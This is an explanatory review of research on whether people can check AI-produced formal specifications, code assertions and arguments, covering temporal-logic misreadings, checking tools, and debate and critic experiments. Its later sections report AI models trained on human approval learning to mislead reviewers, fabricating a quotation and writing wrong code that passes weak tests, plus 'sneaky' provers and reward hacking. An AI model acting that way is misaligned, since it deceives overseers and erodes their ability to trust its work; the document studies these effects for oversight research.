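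This plan works only if people can read specifications. Researchers who use formal logic to control robots often claim that people can. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about what happens over time. Three cited social science research in support, but none used that research in its methods. None of the 25 tested whether anyone besides its authors could interpret a specification.

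Siu and colleagues did find a few experiments on people with formal training. In one, students taking a course on a specification language called Z interpreted its symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%. In another, computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on everyday reasoning, particularly when a specification referred to real-world things.

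### One formula, symbol by symbol

The language that Siu and colleagues studied, signal temporal logic, has exact time windows and measured quantities such as position. They quote the following formula from another paper as a simple case:

(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃)

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| φ₁ is `G[470,491](z < 1.69)` | At every moment from time 470 to time 491, *z* is below 1.69 |
| φ₂ is `G[473,490](v_y ≥ 3.31)` | At every moment from 473 to 490, *v_y* is at least 3.31 |
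| φ₃ is `F[473,491](y < 10.54)` | At one or more moments from 473 to 491, *y* is below 10.54 |
| ∧, ∨ and ¬ | And, or, not |

G stands for "globally" and F for "finally". The formula means that if *z* stays below 1.69 throughout its window, *v_y* must stay at 3.31 or more throughout its own. Otherwise *y* must drop below 10.54 at least once.

The symbol ¬ is easy to misread here. It changes "*z* is always below 1.69" to "*z* is at 1.69 or higher at some moment", not to "*z* is always above 1.69". A reader who gets this right still has to work out what the formula permits. For example, if *z* reaches 1.69 for an instant, the formula no longer limits *v_y*.

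### Does this rule guarantee a win?

Siu and colleagues tested this second skill with a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue agent wins by reaching a flag and bringing it home without running into the red agents, which never move. Participants saw a starting position and a rule the blue agent would obey. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could obey the rule.

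An invented rule shows what makes this hard:

`F[0,20](at_flag) ∧ G[0,40](distance_to_red > 1)`

The rule requires the agent to be at the flag at some point in the first 20 steps and to stay more than one space away from red for 40 steps. An agent that takes the flag home can obey this rule, but so can one that reaches the flag and stays there, which doesn't win. The rule is therefore invalid, even if it also allows many winning plans.

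The 62 participants included members of the public and researchers in formal methods (the use of logic to specify and check systems). Each judged 30 cases and earned more for correct answers. Their average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have averaged 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50%, because half of the rules were valid.

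The participants leaned towards answering "valid". They were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss, by a large margin in both cases. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For a supervisor, wrongly accepting a rule is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because it lets dangerous rules through.

Each participant saw some rules as raw formulas, some as English text with one condition per line, and some as decision trees. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. With roughly 620 verdicts per format, a large difference would probably have shown up. Since the English version had no symbols, unfamiliar notation can't be the main reason for the low scores. But the English was a symbol-by-symbol translation, so the experiment compares three notations for a formal rule and does not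 test ordinary prose.

Participants preferred the English anyway, so preference was again a poor guide to accuracy. Researchers still use ratings. *SpecSyn* (2026), which presents a system that writes specifications with a language model, had people rate from 1 to 5 how well each specification helped them understand a program and captured what the program was meant to do. Raters did not have to find faults in the system's specifications, which scored about as well as the reference ones.

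Siu's participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants most familiar with the field were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues note that these experts rarely check specifications by hand in their own work. They also warn against applying the 45% directly to real robots, since everyone was new to the game and a mistake cost them less than a dollar.

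### Misreadings of "until" and "always"

Experts can also misunderstand the symbols themselves. Two researchers at Brown University attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of the logic above. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew the logic, noticed the mistake. The incident led Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues to survey several classes of students in an applied logic course and 29 researchers who had used the logic before (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022).

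Many of the questions concerned a panel of coloured lights. The formula "Red until Blue" means that the blue light comes on at some point and the red light stays on until then. Readers made two opposite mistakes about it.

| What the lights do | Does it satisfy "Red until Blue"? | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Red stays on forever and blue never comes on | No | Yes, because red never went off too early |
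| Red stays on, then blue comes on while red is still lit | Yes | No, because red should have gone off |

In one class of 57 students, about half made the first mistake when translating formulas into English. They would misread a robot rule such as "hold the load until the clamp closes" in the same way and accept a plan in which the clamp never closes.

Another mistake was to read an "always" into a formula that lacked one. In this logic, a condition without "always" in front of it applies only to the first moment. Suppose an AI system writes this safety rule for a robot:

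`person_near => after(robot_stopped)`

The formula means that if a person is near at the very start, the robot will have stopped one step later. It places no limit on what happens after that, although it looks like a rule that the robot stops whenever a person is near. Four of the 29 researchers misread a formula of this kind, but only about 17 would have seen it, because each researcher was given a random three of the five translation questions.

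Overall, the students mistranslated 23% to 24% of the formulas into English, and the researchers mistranslated 15%. Both groups did worse at writing formulas from English descriptions, where 47% of the students' answers and 28% of the researchers' were wrong. An overseer of an AI system would mostly read formulas, which is the easier task, but the formulas tested here were short.

But a reader who would have made the same mistake is unlikely to notice it in an AI system's formula. One question asked for a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one state. Several people, including researchers, wrote:

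`eventually(Red and after(always(not Red)))`

This means that at some point red is on and then stays off for good. It also allows red to flash on and off any number of times beforehand. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. They didn't give participants a solver, which is a program that can list behaviours satisfying a formula. Such a list could have shown the extra flashes, but the researchers note that a tool won't expose a mistake that the system and the formula share.

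### Programmers judging AI-written assertions

Assertions, lines of code that raise an error when a condition fails, use a notation that programmers read every day. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (July 2026) reported an experiment with 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a description of what it should do and an AI-written assertion about its result. The programmers were to assume that the function was correct and decide whether the assertion was too. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would raise an error on some correct result.

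Participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, whether or not their verdict was right. They spent an average of 123 seconds when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. Python skill, programming experience and practice at writing assertions did not predict accuracy.

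The assertion that fooled them most was about a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they have in common, sorted and without repeats. With clearer variable names, it reads:

```python
assert result == sorted([v for v in list1
    if v in list2 and result.count(v) == 1])
```

The part in square brackets builds a new list. It goes through `list1` and keeps each value `v` that also appears in `list2` and appears exactly once in the result. The assertion then sorts this new list and compares it with the result.

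Suppose the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]. The function correctly returns [1]. The assertion takes the first 1 from `list1`, finds it in `list2`, counts it once in the result and keeps it. It then does the same with the second 1. The new list is [1, 1], which doesn't equal [1], so the program halts with an error although the function's result was correct.

The condition `result.count(v) == 1` makes the assertion persuasive because it seems to remove repeats. But it counts them in the result, which has none, instead of in `list1`, where they occur. A careful reader who tried both examples in the function's description would have seen the assertion pass each time, because the only repeated number is in the second list, where repeats don't cause a problem.

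Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function accepted it. These extreme figures are based on few people, as each assertion received about 14 verdicts on average. The pattern was reversed for a function about matching parentheses, where programmers caught the incorrect assertion 82% of the time but accepted the correct one only 18% of the time. Programmers tended to accept assertions on average, but some correct ones evidently look wrong.

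### Comments in prose

Some assertions came with an English comment. Kaufman and Murali had preregistered a prediction that comments would help, but the comments made no significant difference overall, even when they matched the assertion exactly. Programmers took longest when they had an exact comment (114.5 seconds, compared with 94.3 with no comment), with no measurable benefit.

People were significantly less accurate with comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions than with exact comments. They were also less accurate than with no comment (54.3% compared with 62.7%), though Kaufman and Murali treat that gap as anecdotal. Yet their confidence rose from 3.99 out of 5 with no comment to 4.25 with an incomplete one. Kim and colleagues similarly found that chatbot explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers.

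An AI system that summarises its own formal work is likely to write incomplete comments, since a summary has to leave things out. A reader who relies on such a comment will check the conditions it mentions and may not notice any it omits.

### What such a review removes

Suppose an AI system writes 100 assertions, 10 of them wrong, and programmers review them at these rates.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
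|---|---|---|
| Right assertions, of 90 | 67 | 23 |
| Wrong assertions, of 10 | 5 | 5 |

They reject 23 good assertions along with 5 bad ones, and accept about 72, of which 5 are wrong. This lowers the error rate from 10% to about 7%.

Among the assertions that reviewers accept, the ratio of wrong to right is the original ratio multiplied by *F*/*R*, the acceptance rate for wrong assertions divided by the rate for right ones. Here the original ratio is one to nine, and *F*/*R* is 0.51/0.739, or about 0.69. This factor would be 1 for a useless review and 0 for a perfect one. If only 1% of the assertions were wrong before the review, the same reviewers would reduce that to about 0.7%.

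Adding reviewers reduces errors slowly. If each assertion needed approval from two independent reviewers, the error rate would be about 5%. Getting it below 1% would take seven reviewers, and all seven would approve only about 11 of the 90 correct assertions. Real reviewers would do worse because their mistakes aren't independent. Nearly everyone who saw the assertion about the two lists accepted it, so a second reviewer would seldom have caught the mistake.

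These figures are for people who read without running any code, and a program could easily have caught this kind of error. By Kaufman and Murali's definition, every incorrect assertion raises an error on some correct result. If someone ran the function on a few hundred random lists, one would soon contain a repeated number and the assertion would fail. Someone would then have to decide whether the function or the assertion was wrong, but they would only need to judge whether [1] is the right answer for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4].

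Running correct code won't reveal an assertion that is too weak. Kaufman and Murali describe such an assertion for a function that should return "true" if any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The assertion tests nothing when the function returns "false", so a function that always returned "false" would pass. The Lean statement about *some* price was also too weak to be useful.

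A program can also look for this weakness by planting bugs in the function and counting how many the assertion detects. The programmers' ratings of how completely the assertions covered the functions correlated only weakly with these counts (0.18). Kaufman and Murali conclude that developers have an intuitive sense of completeness, but that seems a generous reading of such a weak correlation.

### Practice and worked examples

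People may just need practice. In *STL*, a follow-up to the capture-the-flag study, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had people draw example paths before answering whether a rule was valid or invalid. The game was simpler than in the earlier study. Blue wins by reaching a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Participants had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the rule before calling it valid, or one losing path that obeyed it before calling it invalid. For one group, a program rejected any path that broke the rule.

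| Group | Accuracy | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|
| No paths required | 62% | 20 |
| Paths, without feedback | 66% | 36 |
| Paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, although drawing paths took about twice as long. The overall figure of 65% is higher than the earlier 45%, but guessing between two answers would give 50%.

The groups were small, with 16 to 18 people each before Hurley and colleagues excluded eight who had given up. Their figures give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of paths with feedback that runs from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 16, so a useful benefit is still possible. They also tested only one session, whereas much of the research supporting this kind of active learning covers a semester or more.

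When a rule was invalid, the people who wrongly accepted it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to follow it but failed to find a path that obeyed it and still lost. Requiring three winning paths may have encouraged them to look for wins rather than losses. One participant did the opposite, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to search for counterexamples, and wonder whether lawyers or forensic accountants would be better at it than logicians.

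Programmers also tend to look for a failing example only after they suspect a fault. Kaufman and Murali asked ten more developers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. In 18 of the 29 cases where these developers thought an assertion was wrong, they worked through an example on which it failed. But in 14 of those 18, they already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it. When an assertion raised no suspicion, they often didn't test it with an example.

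The developers who thought aloud gave only 11 wrong verdicts out of 50, although three of the five functions were among the most misleading in the main experiment. Having to explain their reasoning may have helped them, as self-explanation training helped students understand proofs. But they were also experienced, and all the assertions they read came with exact comments, so their low error rate is only weak evidence that explaining helped.

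### Letting a program find the examples

A program can search for revealing cases far more thoroughly than a person can. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool that does this. An AI model writes several candidate formulas for one request. PICK computes concrete cases on which the candidates disagree, and the user says whether each case should count. PICK discards any candidate that conflicts with two of the user's answers. If no candidates remain, the user learns that something is wrong with the request, the candidates or the user's own answers.

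Prasad and colleagues tested the tool on regular expressions, which are formulas for patterns of text. One problem asked for words of at least two letters, using only a and b, with a b in every even position. The right answer is `((a|b)b)+(a|b)?`. The part before the plus sign means "a or b, then b", the plus sign allows repeats, and the last part allows one extra letter. When 50 people read four candidates and chose one, 19 picked the version without the last part. That version matches only words of even length, so it wrongly excludes "aba". A person can accept or reject "aba" without knowing the notation.

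| Problem | Reading the formulas | Judging cases, formulas visible | Judging cases, formulas hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

The figures are the shares of people who ended with the right formula. For dates, no candidate was right, so the figure is the share who ended with none. The gains on the first two problems were large and statistically significant. For times, only the version with hidden formulas was significantly better than reading, and for variable names neither version was. Showing or hiding the formulas made no significant difference. Of the 13 people in the reading group who said they regularly used regular expressions, none solved both of the first two problems.

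The tool also improved accuracy on access-control policies, which are rules about who may open or change what. On linear temporal logic, it brought novices up to the level of trained people. These are the most encouraging results for human checking of specifications, and users achieved them without reading the specifications. Still, between 16% and 42% of users ended with a wrong result on each regular-expression problem.

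The method needs a language in which a program can always compute where two formulas differ. Regular expressions and linear temporal logic qualify, but general mathematical statements, such as Lean theorem statements, do not. If every candidate contains the same mistake, no disagreement between them will lead the tool to a case that exposes it.

Software can also help readers by checking assertions before anyone sees them. *Viverra* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a program and assertions about it, and a verification program tests whether the assertions can ever fail. The system translates those that pass into English comments. In a study with at least 20 crowdworkers for each version of each question, people who saw the comments answered eight of ten questions about the code more accurately. On a question about the order in which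 a program prints its output, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%.

Wu and colleagues based every question on one of the facts in the comments, so the result shows that people can use a true statement about code, but not that they can spot a false one. The system also checks a reduced version of the program, in which loops run at most five times by default, and the original may behave differently. Wu and colleagues warn that users might take a few verified facts as proof that the whole program is correct. Within those limits, the verification program checks whether an assertion is true of the code, which Kaufman and Murali's programmers found so hard to judge. The user still has to decide whether the verified behaviour is what they wanted and whether the list of facts leaves out something important.

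## Experiments with AI debaters, critics and models trained to convince

In most of the experiments so far, the errors were accidental or planted by the researchers. Training an AI system to win people's approval creates a further danger, because the system may learn to make the errors that people overlook. Researchers have measured this danger and tried debate and criticism as remedies. None of their experiments gave judges the same argument in both prose and a formal language with everything else held equal, so any comparison between the two is indirect.

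### Models trained on human approval

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the first model to give answers with higher predicted ratings. If raters tend to miss some kind of error, this process can reward answers that contain it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in a prose task and a programming task. In the prose task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 reviewers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of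 words) and would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read.

In the programming task, a model wrote Python programs to solve difficult puzzles. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could run it and write their own tests. In both tasks, reviewers earned more money for correct verdicts.

Wen and colleagues tried two rewards for the prose model. One came from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. They had too few human verdicts on programs to do the same for code. In a pilot, reviewers had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues approximated reviewers' verdicts by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its puzzle. This reward had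 a correlation of 0.59 with reviewers' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between reviewers.

| | Prose, reward from verdicts | Prose, reward from user preferences | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False acceptance rate after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Wrong verdicts of all kinds before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts of all kinds after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

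Training raised reviewers' approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but hardly made the answers more correct. The false acceptance rates compare wrong answers to the same questions, because they cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Reviewers put no less effort into checking the trained model's answers. In the prose task they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

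Reviewers accepted a smaller share of wrong programs than of wrong prose arguments, both before and after training. But training raised the false acceptance rate by similar amounts in relative terms, about 60% for code and 50% to 60% for prose, so there is no sign that using code protected reviewers from the effects of training. We also can't attribute the lower starting rate to code, because the questions, reviewers, time limits and rewards all differed, and only the code reviewers could run what they were judging.

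After training, the prose model was better at inventing evidence. One question was how redirecting funds to open-access journals would affect publications and publishers. Before training, the model defended the wrong answer with generalities about saving money. Afterwards it fabricated a quotation with figures for gains to the British and Australian economies, and a reviewer accepted that answer because of the statistics. The trained model also contradicted itself less. The untrained one sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error.

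### Why the code was hard to judge

The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first. An invented example shows how a program can do this:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    return n == 2 or (n > 2 and n % 2 == 1 and n != 9)
```

The function is meant to check whether a number is prime. It gives the right answer for 2, 4, 7 and 9, which are natural choices for a quick test, but it classifies 15 as prime. The special case for 9 would make a reader suspicious in a function this short, but it would be much harder to notice in a long program with many nested conditions.

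The trained model's wrong programs had more complicated branching and fewer helper functions (named pieces of a program that a reader can check separately). Reviewers who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests, which these programs often passed. In one pair of wrong programs, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the puzzle's official tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. But the error in the untrained model's program was easier to find, because it was in a clearly separated function called `check`.

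Reviewers also looked for familiar errors, such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these. It had learned to avoid some of the errors reviewers usually look for, but not errors in general.

Running a program is a mechanical check, but it is a weak one when the tests are few and easy, and training had rewarded the model for passing such tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. For programs, this meant passing every official test, an average of 34 per puzzle. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. A supervisor who rewards a system for passing a weak test should therefore expect that test to become less informative, even when a machine runs it.

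### Helpful and sneaky provers

Training can also make correct work hard to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model only for correct final answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate.

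Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train for legibility, which is how easily a reader can check a piece of reasoning correctly. They used a small model, the verifier, in place of a human reader and trained it in rounds against a larger model, the prover.

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions written by provers from earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives problems along with a randomly chosen role, "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. A sneaky prover earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
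3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models start the next round afresh from their original state.

The sneaky prover forces the verifier to judge solutions by more than their style. With only a helpful prover, the verifier could learn to accept solutions with a certain tone or layout, and the prover could get reward by imitating that style. Ideally, the verifier would accept every correct solution from the helpful prover and reject every wrong one from the sneaky prover.

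Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the sneaky prover generally needed more training before it could fool the verifier. People who had taken no part in the training, given 45 seconds per solution, also judged the helpful prover's later solutions more accurately and quickly than its earlier ones. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and they were correct much more often.

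The sneaky prover's errors became smaller and harder to find. People caught fewer of them in later rounds, although this result comes from a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. In one late example, the prover translated words into the wrong equation, as in the derivation about the shop price.

The helpful prover's solutions were more legible, but it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They suggest that a model might avoid it by finding its answer in whatever way works best and then writing a separate, checkable solution. Formal proofs already allow this separation.

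This version of the method needs problems with known answers. Whether it worked also depended on the verifier's size. Verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power worked, but one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues note that poor settings might explain both failures. If they don't, this kind of training might not make a system legible when it is far more capable than its verifier.

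### Early debates with human judges

The judge of a debate hears both sides of a case, unlike Wen's and Kirchner's reviewers, who saw only one. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears one system argue for one answer. Most early experiments with people used questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. Short debates did not help judges in two studies from 2022, but judges did better with debate than with consultancy in a 2023 study with members of New York University's debate team. Julian Michael describes that study in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with neither. The debaters could quote from the story, so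 part of the benefit may have come from showing judges evidence they lacked.

An attempt to replace the stories with code failed. Five people who couldn't program had to decide which of two outputs a function would produce from a given input, with help from either two AI debaters or one consultant. Running the function would have answered each question immediately. The researchers gave up after two pilots. On easy questions, the models argued for wrong outputs too poorly to mislead anyone, and on harder ones, the models on both sides made too many mistakes. The pilots therefore don't show whether people who can't program could judge a debate between competent systems.

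### A critic for a weaker model

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied debates in which the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. All the judges were language models, so the results are about weaker models supervising stronger ones and may not apply to human judges.

A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its answer with no critic. The problems were 976 programming puzzles and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must work out the rule that transforms one grid into another.

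Their main measure, macro-F1, averages a score for recognising right answers and a score for recognising wrong ones. Unlike accuracy, it heavily penalises a judge that calls every answer right. If 60.8% of the answers are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378 out of 1. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later added the changes in accuracy in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a blog post about the study.

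| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grids | 15.7 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 0.6 |

Debate's gains over consultancy were statistically significant for the first three pairings but not for the other two. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain in macro-F1 for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points because the judge did better in consultancy.

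In the three successful pairings, the critic helped the judge avoid accepting wrong answers, the more dangerous kind of mistake. The judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected stayed about the same.

### The tree that could not exist

One programming puzzle shows how the critic helped. A tree starts at one node (the root) and branches downwards, and a node's subtree is that node and everything below it. The program receives two numbers, *n* and *s*, and has to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, if such a tree exists.

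The total is smallest for a star, in which every other node hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree contains all *n* nodes, and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees contains one, so the total is *n* + (*n* − 1) = 2*n* − 1. The proposer's program ruled out a request only if *s* was less than *n*, which is too weak a test. It treated a request with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3 as possible, but three nodes can form only a star, with a total of 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, or a chain, with a total of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

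In the first version of their post, Elasky and colleagues report that the judge accepted this program when there was no critic. It checked the puzzle's examples and one trivial case, and presented the results in a table that looked thorough, but it never tried an input that would expose the fault. When there was a critic, the critic pointed out the lower limit of 2*n* − 1 and gave a failing case. The judge then derived the limit itself, traced an input such as *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, and rejected the program.

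The critic reduced a judgement about a whole program to a small calculation, which is how a critic is supposed to help in the theory of debate. This was possible because the puzzle is exactly defined, so one counterexample proves the program wrong and the proposer can't reinterpret the question. A supervisor could also have run the program on the critic's input instead of having a judge trace it.

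A correct objection did not always persuade the judge. In another puzzle, the gpt-oss proposer wrote a program that worked for every whole number from 1 upwards but failed for 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge responded with a table that included a special rule for 0, which the program did not contain, and confidently dismissed the objection.

### Did the judges test the objections?

Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done their own checking. In the three successful pairings, judges had checked in at least 78% of cases in every format. The gpt-oss judge had checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. For the smallest Qwen judge, the range was 61% to 67% without a critic and 25% to 53% with one. These two judges tended to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it.

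They also had less to gain from their critics, because the critics were no better than they were at telling right answers from wrong ones. Five pairings are too few to separate this explanation from the lack of checking.

Later analysis suggests that the successful judges were less careful than they had seemed. The rewritten post reports the judges' recall, the share of right answers they accept as right. For the judge in the larger Qwen pairing, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, even though the transcript review had found this judge checking in at least 97% of its correct verdicts after debates. Harder questions probably explain some of the gap, but Elasky and colleagues now think the judges were likely "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion.

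If so, a supervisor could get much of the benefit by accepting the critic's verdict directly, but would then have to trust a copy of the system under supervision. These critics were not trained to win, so their reliability here is weak evidence about critics with an incentive to mislead the judge.

Julian Michael made a related objection in a comment on the post. He argued that a critic that is free to agree isn't an opponent, and that the set-up resembles a grading aid more than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it isn't adversarial. They had chosen it partly because it allows a fairer comparison with consultancy, since neither side has to defend a claim it judges to be false.

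The later speeches in a debate added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's first message reached the same verdict as judges of full debates in 94% to 99% of cases. One independent criticism was as useful as a debate and required fewer resources.

The rewritten post also adds mathematics problems. The macro-F1 scores show what the proposer's defence of its own answer did to the judge:

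| Pairing and problems | Answer only | Answer with proposer's defence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, grids | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus, grids | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Larger Qwen pairing, code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Larger Qwen pairing, mathematics | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss, mathematics | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |

In mathematics, both judges did worse after reading the defence than when they saw only the answer. For gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy only because debate avoided this loss, and debate was no better than showing the judge the answer alone. An oversight method that asks a system to justify its answer can therefore make the judge do worse.

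Mathematics also caused a problem for the critics because models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps. Finding a bad step therefore didn't show that the answer was wrong. Refuting an argument helps the judge only if the judge's task is to assess that argument, or if the answer actually depends on it.

Before these positive results, Elasky and Nakasako reported in February 2026 that debate did not meaningfully improve accuracy on code and reasoning problems for two other pairings, GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B. The later successes all came from more capable models.

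### People judging debates in prose

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners, that nobody can check by running a program. Each participant chose between two statements, for example that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight, or that it supported only exploratory research. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

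| What participants saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, then the same question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The gain in the first row, a rise from 38 to 53 correct participants out of 92, was statistically significant. But 53 out of 92 isn't significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. People who gave up a false belief and then guessed would also have raised accuracy from 41%, so the result is better evidence that debate weakens false beliefs than that it leads people to the truth. Accuracy was about nine points higher after debate than after consultancy, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

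The related question tested whether participants had learned something about the topic as a whole. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to this question. But the gain was not significant, and the 95% confidence interval for final accuracy runs from 49% to 67%, so the result is consistent with no benefit.

Confidence was more informative here than in the assertion experiment, where programmers were equally sure of their right and wrong verdicts. Carro and colleagues pooled these participants with others who read a debate before a group discussion. All participants together were right 61.3% of the time, but those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time. When several people's answers were combined, with more weight for confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Group discussion added nothing to what participants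 had gained from reading the debate.

Debates helped model judges less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. These models already knew many of the answers, which left little room for improvement. For these claims, critics also had no equivalent of a failing input that a judge could trace.

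Carro and colleagues also summarise two 2026 papers in which debate was part of a model's training. Wells and colleagues raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning by using a weaker model as judge, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that training through debate led to less reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended) than ordinary training on AI feedback. A critic may therefore reduce, but not remove, the problem that Wen and colleagues found.

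*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) provides somewhat stronger evidence that debate helps human judges. The 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed factual claims about the disease. They could question the AI systems, which had access to relevant sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, across 448 consultancies.

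The advantage of debate came mainly from judges with mainstream views, who were right 71.1% of the time after debate and 55.9% after consultancy. Sceptical judges scored 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that was not significant.

In the consultancies, where a single system argued to the judge, judges ended up siding with it in about 84% of the sessions where it argued for the truth and 63% of those where it argued for a falsehood. The ratio of the second figure to the first is 0.75, close to the 0.69 for programmers reading AI-written assertions, so both groups removed only a modest share of the errors. Judges who began with the right answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when the consultant argued against it.

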